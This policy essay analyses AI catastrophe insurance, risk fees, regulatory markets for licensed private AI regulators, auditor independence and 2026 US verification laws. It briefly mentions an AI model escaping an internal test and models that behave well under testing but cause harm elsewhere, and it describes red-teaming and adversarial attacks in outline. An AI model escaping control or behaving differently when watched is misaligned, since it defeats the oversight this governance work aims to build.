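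Trout's solution is to encourage the developers to form a mutual, with the threat that if they failed to agree, the government would make insurers form a joint pool like ANI. The pool would charge more and probably do less to prevent accidents. Trout prefers a mutual because the developers who owned it would benefit from every accident it prevented and could lend it engineers. Most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, and even critics of regulation by insurance accept that mutuals can work well.

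A mutual for AI would have far fewer members than the nuclear industry's second layer, which spreads losses over 95 reactors. Suppose five developers each bought $2bn of cover at 1% a year. The mutual would collect $100m a year and need 20 years of premiums to pay one full claim. It would have to raise a large reserve at the start, buy reinsurance or call on its members for money after an accident. The developers can probably afford this, but much of the risk would then stay with them.

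The members would also elect the board that decides how strict to be. If all five wanted to release models faster, they might agree on lenient terms. Trout would require the insurer to hold a high rating for financial strength, which should stop it from charging recklessly low premiums. But with enough capital, the insurer could still accept weak safety conditions.

### How much cover would be enough?

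The worked example, in which a $200m precaution halves a 1% yearly chance of a $100bn accident, provides a test of whether an insurance mandate is large enough. The table shows how much the precaution would save the developer in premiums if the premium equalled the insurer's expected loss. It leaves out any losses the developer would have to pay beyond the policy.

| Size of cover | What the figure represents | Yearly saving on the premium |
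|---|---|---|
| $300m | Reported upper limit of OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks | $1.5m |
| $2bn | Minimum in Trout's narrow mandate | $10m |
| $16.3bn | Total cover for an accident at one American reactor | $81.5m |
| $20bn | Most that Trout thinks one company can assemble | $100m |
| $40bn | Point at which the precaution pays for itself | $200m |

A $2bn mandate would require nearly seven times OpenAI's reported cover, but the saving would pay for only a twentieth of the precaution. Real premiums might provide a stronger incentive because insurers add a large margin when they are uncertain. If $2bn of cover cost 8% a year, or $160m, and the precaution halved the price, the developer would save $80m. But this stronger incentive depends on high premiums, and one attraction of a mutual is that it would charge less.

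The insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover. A developer that legally needed the policy would then have to spend the $200m or stop work. A profit-seeking insurer would have little reason to require the precaution, since it would save the insurer only $10m a year in expected claims. A mutual might require it anyway, because the public reaction to a disaster would hurt its members far more than the insurance claim would. The premium alone would not be enough, so Trout's $2bn mandate depends on developers caring about their shared reputation and using the mutual to protect it.

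### Other ways to provide the money

The three-layer scheme that insurers and AI researchers proposed in July 2026 would put much more at stake than Trout's $2bn, because its industry pool would be in the low tens of billions of dollars. But the effect on each developer depends on how the pool divides losses among its members. With a $20bn pool, the precaution would reduce the pool's expected losses by $100m a year. If five developers shared those losses equally, the one that paid for the precaution would save only $20m a year. To strengthen the incentive, the pool would have to charge careless members more, which the nuclear industry's second layer does not do.

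Another proposal would make developers share any liability that the company at fault could not pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that each developer would then have a reason to monitor its rivals, and that they might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. The nuclear industry offers a test of this idea. Congress added a layer of shared liability in 1975, but according to Trout, owners did not create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The prospect of having to pay only after a disaster evidently did not worry them enough, which is one reason to prefer premiums that developers pay in advance.

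Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, would bring in investors' money. Investors buy the bond, and a separate company holds their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors yearly interest, known as a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes towards paying for the damage, and the investors lose some or all of it.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds of this kind for AI. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, giving a coupon of 10–14%. Five developers each paying $10m a year could together support $350m to $500m of cover. The article suggests this might grow to $3bn–$5bn within years.

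The coupon would depend partly on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which would grade each developer's safety. At the initial size of the bond issue, though, a good grade would save a developer little. If it was responsible for $100m of the bonds, cutting its coupon from 14% to 10% would save it $4m a year. Bond investors also have less control than an insurer that inspects its clients. They would rely on the index's compiler, which would not necessarily lose money if its grades were wrong.

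Deciding when the bond pays is also difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a certain amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event might cause no harm. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. This would avoid disputes over which company was to blame, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

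AI bonds would also be riskier for investors than hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators assumed. But they might equally refuse because they didn't trust the index or already owned too many technology shares.

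The Institute for Law & AI supports compulsory liability insurance for a different reason. In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, it warns against letting developers choose their own verifiers and argues that an insurer, by contrast, puts its own capital behind its assessment. This advantage is clearest when the insurer keeps a large part of the risk. An insurer that passed nearly all of it on to reinsurers or a government fund would have much less to lose from a lenient assessment.

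### Can anyone price the risk?

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers would struggle to judge a particular developer, but replies that a government agency would too, since most of the experts work for the developers. A mutual could at least use the developers' experts. The information gap that CSIS stresses matters less for a mandate covering a handful of companies that build their own models.

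Trout also offers nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The government's main safety study had estimated one per 20,000 years. When the NRC reviewed actual incidents in 1992, the insurers' figure proved more accurate. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* likewise found that insurers' implicit estimates were better than the government's.

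The insurers' estimate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years looks much too high today. At that rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have one about every four years, but no American commercial reactor has suffered core damage since 1979. The plants may have become safer, or the insurers may have been charging extra for uncertainty. Either way, the insurers were right to be more cautious than the government at the time, but their success is weaker evidence of accurate pricing than it first appears.

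ANI has also never had to price a whole catastrophe. It covers the first $500m of losses, and its maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957, adjusted for inflation. Estimating the chance that losses will reach $500m is easier than estimating whether they will total $5bn or $90bn.

Trout finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have recognised, even if they are unsure of the odds. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with COVID-19, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 2001 attacks, insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and the price of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout therefore wants the mandate to make insurers search systematically for new threats, perhaps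 with the government.

This would help with dangers someone can imagine, but AI is harder to model than a reactor. Nuclear engineers know how a cooling system works and can estimate how often a pump fails. Nobody can yet give a comparable account of how a new AI model might cause a disaster, and the next model may behave differently. Insurers could still charge more for larger deployments or require a specific safeguard, but their prices would be informed guesses for some time.

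### Would a mandate weaken regulation?

Insurers that have to pay for AI disasters might lobby against laws that would make their clients liable for more. Trout gives three reasons not to worry too much about this. Lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, courts often award more when a defendant has insurance, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had much influence on those reforms.

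These answers fit an ordinary insurer better than a mutual. A mutual would belong to the AI developers, so it would share their political interests as well as their risks. Under Price-Anderson, the government's authority to cover new reactors has an expiry date, which Congress has extended five times, most recently by 40 years to the end of 2065. The industry still considers the liability limits essential for building new reactors. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) recommends an expiry date for government support of AI, as in Price-Anderson, but the nuclear example suggests that politicians may keep renewing that support.

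A related worry is that successful private inspectors would give governments an excuse not to build their own expertise. Trout replies that private and public regulation often help each other. Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags, for instance, and INPO could turn to the NRC when a company ignored it.

Recent events in nuclear power partly support the worry. In March 2026 the NRC adopted a new inspection system that, combined with other changes, cuts its routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives improved industry performance as one reason, along with better technology and instructions from Congress and the president. If INPO helped improve that performance, it also helped make the case for fewer government inspections. INPO still inspects plants, but it keeps its safety index mostly private, so its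 work can't fully replace public oversight.

Nuclear power already had a strong regulator before INPO existed, whereas AI would start with a much weaker one. If a mutual insurer could threaten a careless AI developer only with the loss of its insurance, it would need a government able to enforce the insurance mandate.

### Paying for extinction in advance

Insurance pays after a loss, so it could not compensate anyone for human extinction, which some AI researchers think is a real possibility. A developer also has no financial reason to insure against it. Trout argues that insurers could still reduce this risk indirectly, because the precautions that prevent smaller catastrophes may also help to prevent the largest. This is plausible for a model that escapes its developer's control, but less reassuring if a more capable model could defeat safeguards that worked on its predecessors.

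The law professor Gabriel Weil would let courts add punitive damages when a model causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an uninsurable disaster, so that developers pay for the larger risk too. Trout objects that this would stretch the law, possibly beyond what the Constitution allows, and require juries to guess how closely the modest harm was related to the possible disaster. Developers might also find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to build safer models.

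Trout proposed that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on the expected harm from disasters that no insurer could cover. Developers would pay in advance because such a disaster could leave no one to collect the money afterwards. The government would call this an indemnity programme, but for extinction it would work as a tax on risk.

To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the group predicts that 15% of experts will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, and 30% do. Those experts gain because their answer was twice as common as predicted, and the others lose. In theory, each expert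 does best by answering honestly if they believe that enough of the others are being honest.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee and making sure independent experts greatly outnumber the developers.

The fees would help pay for safety research, with a matching formula that favours projects supported by several developers. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. A project that received $100m from one developer would get nothing extra, while one that received $25m from each of four developers would get another $300m from the government, for a total of $400m. This would reward companies for supporting research that they can all use. But companies could agree to back one another's favourite projects, so the government would have to watch for collusion.

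The survey can reward experts for revealing what they believe, but those beliefs may still be wrong. Nuclear insurers could eventually compare their estimates with decades of reactor operation, while experts on extinction will never have a record to learn from. Trout's sample question has experts estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If fees depended only on those estimates, a developer that took the $200m precaution would lower its rivals' fees as much as its own. To reward the careful developer, the survey would have to cover each company's safeguards, and the experts would need enough access to judge them.

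## Regulatory markets: the proposal for licensed private regulators

Anyone who sets a developer's insurance premium or risk fee needs somebody to judge its safeguards, and most people with the expertise to do so work for developers. In December 2019, Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first circulated a proposal to create a market for this expertise. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments decide which outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators, but it could choose which.

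### How the market would work

A government would state each outcome it wants as a number or a principle. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate, or require that the public stay confident in road safety. A company or non-profit would earn a licence to regulate by showing that its methods achieve the outcome. This regulator could use written rules and inspections, or software that searches driving data for signs of danger. Its licence and its contract with each client would together let it impose requirements and collect fines. The government would keep checking the results, and could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence. AIUC-1, by contrast, is voluntary, and AIUC itself sets the requirements.

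Regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to achieve the required safety outcome. Clark and Hadfield say regulators would not compete on how much safety they deliver, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. This is the proposal's central claim, and it holds only if the government can tell when a regulator is falling short.

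Clark and Hadfield expect the government's job to become easier, since it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose one another's cheating. Safety researchers could quit AI companies to found regulators, which would pay for research that governments can't afford.

A private regulator could work in several countries. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of seven regulators that check whether facial recognition treats different groups fairly. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks a panel, like a jury, to judge test cases. One country might license all seven, while another rejects the panel and a third rejects the data audits. A company would choose a regulator licensed in the countries where it wanted to sell, and no country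 would have to adopt another's rules.

### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark think existing approaches to AI regulation have two deficits. The technical deficit is that governments can't turn broad goals into precise requirements. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when they wrote, called for human oversight of high-risk systems but did not make clear who should oversee what, or when. Even experts can trust an AI system's recommendations too much, and some research suggests that explaining how a model works makes people more likely to accept its mistakes. Governments also have less money than large technology companies to spend on such problems. Alphabet spent $16.5bn on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6bn.

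Governments usually respond by leaving the details to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which creates the democratic deficit. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public has to buy a standard to read it. This hardly mattered for standards on the size of screw threads, but in 2021 ISO published a document on bias in AI that offers statistical measures of unfairness. Courts and legislatures have argued for decades over what counts as discrimination, and Hadfield and Clark say engineers have no authority to settle that question.

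The proposal would have elected governments choose the ends and private regulators choose the means, but ends and means are hard to separate. In the facial recognition example, a regulator that audits training data and one that convenes a panel define fairness differently. The government could refuse to license either one, but if it licensed both, each company would choose which definition applied to it.

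The authors also have ties to the industry they want to regulate. Anthropic would be one of the companies hiring a regulator, and Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI in 2023. Their proposal would still give developers less freedom than they have now, because it would make outside regulation compulsory.

### The drone example

Clark and Hadfield use commercial drones as an example. A drone uses a machine-learning model to interpret what its camera sees, and an attacker can fool such models with tiny changes to an image. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a model classified it as a gibbon with very high confidence. An attacker might similarly make a delivery drone misread its surroundings.

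A national aviation agency or a city would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. It would then require companies that sell or fly drones to use only models overseen by a licensed regulator. Cities could accept one another's licences, so that a regulator approved in Los Angeles could also work in San Francisco.

The regulator would help its clients train models to resist attacks, and would test the models against kinds of attack it had kept secret. Such training is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary work, so regulators can compete on price and performance. Suppose the limit is one successful attack per 100,000 flights. Regulator A charges a delivery company $200,000 a year, but its training makes the drones slower and costs the company $500,000 in lost deliveries. Regulator B charges $400,000, but its training costs the company only $100,000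 in lost deliveries. The company chooses B, which is $200,000 cheaper overall, and A has to improve its method or lose more clients.

Suppose A tries to win clients back by relaxing its tests, and successful attacks on their drones rise to three per 100,000 flights. If those clients make ten million flights a year, the agency should see about 300 successful attacks, when it allows only 100, and can revoke A's licence. The agency could also hire people to attack the drones instead of waiting for criminals to do so.

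To preserve competition, the government might cap each regulator's market share and require regulators to give a departing client's test results to the client's new regulator. Clark and Hadfield also suggest that industry could start such a market before any law existed. For example, a consortium of drone companies could license the first regulators and later pass that job to a public agency.

Drones suit the proposal unusually well. There would be many companies to regulate, and flights and successful attacks are things an agency can count.

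### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts the idea to the largest AI developers and makes participation voluntary. Dean Ball was then a fellow at two think tanks and at Fathom, a non-profit that has since promoted independent verification organisations. A government commission would license private bodies that write their own safety and security standards. A developer could ask one of these bodies for a certificate and would then face an audit every year.

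In return, the developer would receive a safe harbour from liability when customers misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to steal from a bank, the bank could not sue the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbour would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so a company whose model escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could still face a claim.

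Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like the telephone network or electricity, and that the law does not make a phone company pay for frauds its customers commit by phone. Ball imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. If the seller of the water were liable for everything the drinkers later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell it for long. Ball also worries that randomly chosen juries would write the first rules for AI, and that a single bad verdict could set back the American industry. About half the money awarded in such lawsuits goes to lawyers and other costs rather than to victims.

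One weakness of the comparison with a phone company is that an AI developer can do a good deal to prevent misuse. Ball's own paper lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models resistant to manipulation among the safeguards for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, whereas a phone company can't train its network to refuse a fraudster's call. Being able to prevent misuse is the usual reason for making somebody liable for it. Ball answers that the certifier, not a jury, should check that the developer has taken these precautions.

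### Why companies would comply

The two designs give companies very different reasons to take part.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company take part? | Yes | No |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government | The private regulator, if the government finds it competent |
| Main reason to comply | Legal duty, backed by penalties | Protection from lawsuits over misuse |
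| If the company breaks the rules | The regulator can fine it | It can lose its protection |
| If the regulator is too lenient | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection |

Ball's incentive is only as strong as the liability it removes. Suppose half of the $1bn expected yearly loss in the worked example comes from customers' misuse, and developers are strictly liable for it. A developer rich enough to pay for the whole $100bn accident would save $500m a year by getting certified, so it would accept a standard that required the $200m precaution. For a developer that can lose only $10bn, the same protection is worth $50m a year, which is less than the precaution costs. It would have little reason to join, even though ordinary liability deters it least.

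Under a negligence rule, a developer that already takes reasonable care expects to pay little, so the legal protection is worth less to it than to a careless rival. Ball also expects certificates to help developers win business customers, especially in regulated industries, and this could matter more than the legal protection.

A safe harbour also removes part of a certified developer's incentive to go beyond the standard, as Weil and Arnold warned in their comments on the California report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Ball suggests milder versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500m of damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A $500m limit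 would preserve the incentive to prevent a $100bn accident but would give developers much less reason to sign up.

Fathom, which turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, now calls for compulsory verification where a failure could be catastrophic, as with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI. Under the plan in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, verification would stay voluntary for other harms to people and property. This division is sensible because the developers most willing to risk a catastrophe are also the least likely to volunteer. Even the voluntary system needs help from the state, since Fathom accepts in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers could not price AI risk without liability rules. Legislators have since borrowed from both designs.

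### Would paid regulators be lenient?

In both designs, the company chooses and pays its regulator, so Gabriel Weil's warning about developers shopping for a lenient verifier applies to both. Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in his AI Frontiers essay that competition would make the verifiers worse, though it is supposed to improve them. He also argues that a liability shield makes an easy pass more valuable.

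Supporters often reply that Underwriters Laboratories has taken manufacturers' money for decades and kept its reputation. Weil points out that a faulty toaster usually harms the people who bought it, so buyers want honest tests and manufacturers have to provide them. Many of the people a frontier model could harm are not its developer's customers, so those customers have much less reason to insist on a strict verifier.

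The best-known failure of this kind is the credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Clark and Hadfield discuss it at length as a warning for their own proposal. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1930s, American regulators began to write ratings into their rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds that the agencies considered speculative. In the 1970s, the agencies began to charge the borrowers. By then, a borrower needed a good rating to sell bonds to many banks and pension funds, so the rating it paid for was close to a permit.

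The ratings were often badly wrong. Orange County, California, received the highest rating for a bond issue a few months before it went bankrupt in 1994, and the energy company Enron kept a high rating until its collapse in 2001. In the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies very quickly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from AAA, the top grade, to junk.

Some evidence links the errors to competition for clients. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2019 study by Baghai and Becker of ratings of securities backed by commercial mortgages. The study found that after Standard & Poor's damaged its reputation with errors that forced it to withdraw ratings, it won back business by rating more optimistically than its rivals. This suggests that accuracy was not what clients wanted.

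But the agencies also had almost no supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began approving certain agencies in 1973 without creating a system to oversee them, and it shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power but forbade it to regulate how the agencies reached their ratings. After the crisis, Congress created an office to review each agency every year, but its public reports don't name the agencies that break the rules. Clark and Hadfield blame the lack of government oversight, while Weil blames how the agencies were paid. We can't separate the two explanations using this history, because issuers were paying the agencies while almost no one supervised them.

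### The Gujarat experiment

A randomised trial in India gives more direct evidence. The state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to undergo regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to an alternative system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

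The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team visited a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory was not choosing and paying them.

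The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the state's environmental regulator.

This strongly supports Weil's diagnosis, since auditors whom the factories chose and paid concealed most violations, not just a few borderline ones. The trial provides weaker evidence about which remedies work, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Random assignment and the central fund removed the auditors' reason to please the factory, while the repeat visits made it risky to invent a reading. A reform that adopted only one of these changes might achieve much less.

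### Paying and choosing verifiers differently

AI evaluators already face similar pressures. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Some evaluators have tried to set rules for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. It also says that evaluators should not have other significant business with those companies or accept payment that depends on their findings.

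These rules would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the prospect of being hired again by the factory was enough to make Gujarat's auditors report false readings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the same point about access to AI models, which evaluators need and developers can withhold. It argues that the forum's more detailed guidelines can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that they overlook recent employment and pending job offers.

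People also move between these organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, who sits on the board of METR and once advised another evaluator, Transluce. These ties show how small the field is, but not that anybody has softened a finding. A strict ban on industry connections would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry, and keeping recent arrivals off the board.

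A pooled fund would more directly reduce assessors' dependence on repeat business. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A developer unhappy with a strict assessor could not replace it. The fund's managers would need protection from the companies' influence, but they would not lose income when a developer failed a test.

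Random assignment would go further, because there would be no choice of assessor for anyone to influence. It would be harder to arrange in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a team that is good at testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may know little about biology. A government could still draw at random from a short list of assessors for each subject. But with so few developers, an assessor would soon be assigned to the same developer again, so developers would also have to be kept from influencing who is on the list.

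Both remedies conflict with the original proposal. Hadfield and Clark want companies to choose their regulators because they expect competition for clients to produce cheaper and better methods. That competition ends if a fund assigns the regulators. Regulators could still compete if the fund gave more work to those whose findings held up when another team repeated the tests. They would then compete on accuracy, which seems better suited to catastrophic risks, even if it did less to keep costs down.

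### Can governments police the regulators?

Hadfield and Clark say the government would withdraw a lenient regulator's licence. Weil replies that this needs a public body with the expertise to second-guess technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. If a government had such a body, it would have much less reason to hire private regulators.

The objection is sound but overstated. In Gujarat, the second team needed the same skills as the auditors but visited only a sample of factories. A government that can afford 20 first-rate evaluators might be able to repeat one test in ten even if it couldn't supervise every developer. The more serious danger is that it won't pay for even that much checking. Before two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, American aviation regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Government investigators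 had already found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work across the industry, had reviewed only nine of them in a year.

Clark and Hadfield find a more encouraging example in medical devices. Five countries, including the United States and Japan, accept safety audits from the same group of private auditors. Manufacturers choose and pay the auditor, and government officials observe some audits to check the auditors' work. By August 2018 the scheme had 14 auditors, and the number of participating manufacturers had grown from 222 to 2,711 in under two years. That shows the arrangement is practical and popular with manufacturers, but not that it made devices safer, which Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge.

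A government must also be willing to carry out its threat. So many financial rules relied on credit ratings that the SEC could not easily have banned a major agency. Clark and Hadfield conclude that a regulatory market must never depend this heavily on one regulator. They accept that this will be difficult where only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must face a real risk of losing them. Fathom thinks a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

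Ball's version makes the threat of revoking a regulator's licence more powerful but harder to use. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient regulator, and B's model then causes a disaster. The commission can revoke the regulator's licence, which strips A of its protection from lawsuits too. A therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator it knows is careless, and it will often know this long before the government does. But with five developers and two regulators, one revocation could expose half the industry to lawsuits. Ball wants the commission to act only in cases of serious misconduct, so a regulator that was a little too lenient would probably keep its licence.

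The law could also make verifiers liable when they are wrong, since the rating agencies' legal protection contributed to the failures before 2008. A June 2026 paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs rejects strict liability for AI auditors and recommends transparency about audits and rules for how auditors govern themselves. Strict liability could bankrupt a small evaluator over an accident that no reasonable test would have predicted. Liability only for knowingly false or reckless findings would avoid that problem, though a victim would have to prove what the evaluator knew. Weil would avoid the need for such proof by giving the verifier's job to insurers.

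### Can anyone measure the outcomes?

All this policing depends on someone being able to tell a good result from a bad one. In Gujarat, the second team could put a probe in the same chimney, and in the drone example, the government could count attacks. For the worst risks from frontier AI, there may be nothing to count until it is too late to prevent the harm.

In the worked example, the $200m precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100bn accident from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose a strict regulator insists on the precaution and a lenient one doesn't, and each oversees one developer. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of an accident-free record, and the lenient one has a 90% chance. A government that judged them by results would very likely renew both licences. Meanwhile, developers would have noticed that choosing the lenient regulator saves them $200m a year. If the government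 can't measure the outcome, regulators will compete on leniency, which Hadfield and Clark's design was supposed to prevent.

Governments can instead measure other things, such as how a model responds to test questions. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the law journal version of the proposal, describes a Chinese standard for generative AI. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. This rule is clear and enforceable, but a model could answer 25 of the 500 forbidden questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but one good answer about making a biological weapon might be enough to cause serious harm.

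Hadfield and Clark would address the problem by starting with expert judgement and adding numbers later. Their example is companies that do "red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find out whether it can be made to do something dangerous. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license a company only if its work justified "high confidence" that the best-known attacks could not make a model help terrorists produce certain biological weapons. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant, reassess the companies often, and write more specific requirements as they learned.

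This is a reasonable way to start, and a government has no obvious alternative. But it loses some of the proposal's appeal. Because the experts couldn't observe a regulator's results, they would judge its methods, and they might mistake a promising new method for a weak one. They would also decide how much risk the public should bear. Like ISO's committees, they would be unelected, although a government would appoint them and could replace them.

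In red-teaming, one successful attack proves that a model is unsafe, though failed attacks can't prove that it is safe. The government could therefore pay a second team to attack models that a licensed company had already passed, as the researchers in Gujarat sent a second team to the chimneys. If the second team regularly succeeded with methods that the first should have known, the experts would have evidence of leniency without waiting for a disaster. The check would work best for misuse, where testers can do roughly what a criminal would do. It would be less useful for catching a model that behaves well in every test and causes harm only in circumstances that neither team thought to try.

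## Independent verification laws in Virginia, Connecticut, California and Congress

In 2026, American legislators began writing private regulators of AI into law, calling them independent verification organisations (IVOs). Three states passed laws on IVOs that year, and members of both parties introduced a federal bill in the House of Representatives.

| | Virginia | Connecticut | California | Congress |
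|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SB 384 and HB 797 | HB 5222, section 47 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 |
| Effect | Orders a study | Creates a pilot with up to five IVOs | Creates a voluntary scheme | Would make the largest developers hire an IVO |
| Who approves IVOs | Nobody yet | Department of Consumer Protection | Government Operations Agency | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
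| Status | Law | Law | Law | Not passed |

No IVO appears to be operating under any of them yet.

### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia was the first to act, and its law is the most limited. It directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs, according to Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes the idea. Because the law only requires a study, developers have no verification to pass or fail. That probably helped it pass the legislature, by votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

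Connecticut followed in May with a pilot, set out in one section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). That section replaces a similar one in another bill, SB 5. The consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy, a research centre at the University of Connecticut, will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. In a statement published by Fathom, Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the original proposal for regulatory markets, said the law turned the concept into "a working framework" that companies join for the benefits of being verified.

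The department already handles licences for professional engineers, who can sit a standard examination. AI verifiers have no equivalent, so the department will have to judge whether an applicant's methods are sound. Gabriel Weil's objection to private verifiers, that the government needs its own expertise to supervise them, is especially strong for a state agency with so many other duties.

The institute may also struggle to tell whether verification improved safety. Careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, just as the drivers who let their insurers monitor them were already safer than average. Verified companies might therefore have fewer accidents even if verification had no effect. The institute would learn more by having a second team repeat some of the IVOs' tests, as researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat.

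### How California dropped the liability shield

California's SB 813 began much closer to Dean Ball's plan to give certified developers legal protection. Fathom, an outside group, sponsored the bill, which in California means proposing it and campaigning for it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version. Under the 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private regulators for three years at a time. These regulators would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that no longer met their requirements.

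In a lawsuit over an injury or damaged property, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. This was one of Ball's milder alternatives to a full safe harbour. Victims in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, but a state-approved certificate would still have been powerful evidence to show a jury.

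A Senate committee shelved the bill in May 2025, according to the voting record in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, revived it in January 2026. The new version had no presumption, and a state commission would have chosen the verifiers. In August, legislators dropped the commission too and gave the job to an existing agency. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed with no votes against, although some commentary in August reported that the bill had failed. The governor signed it on 9 September.

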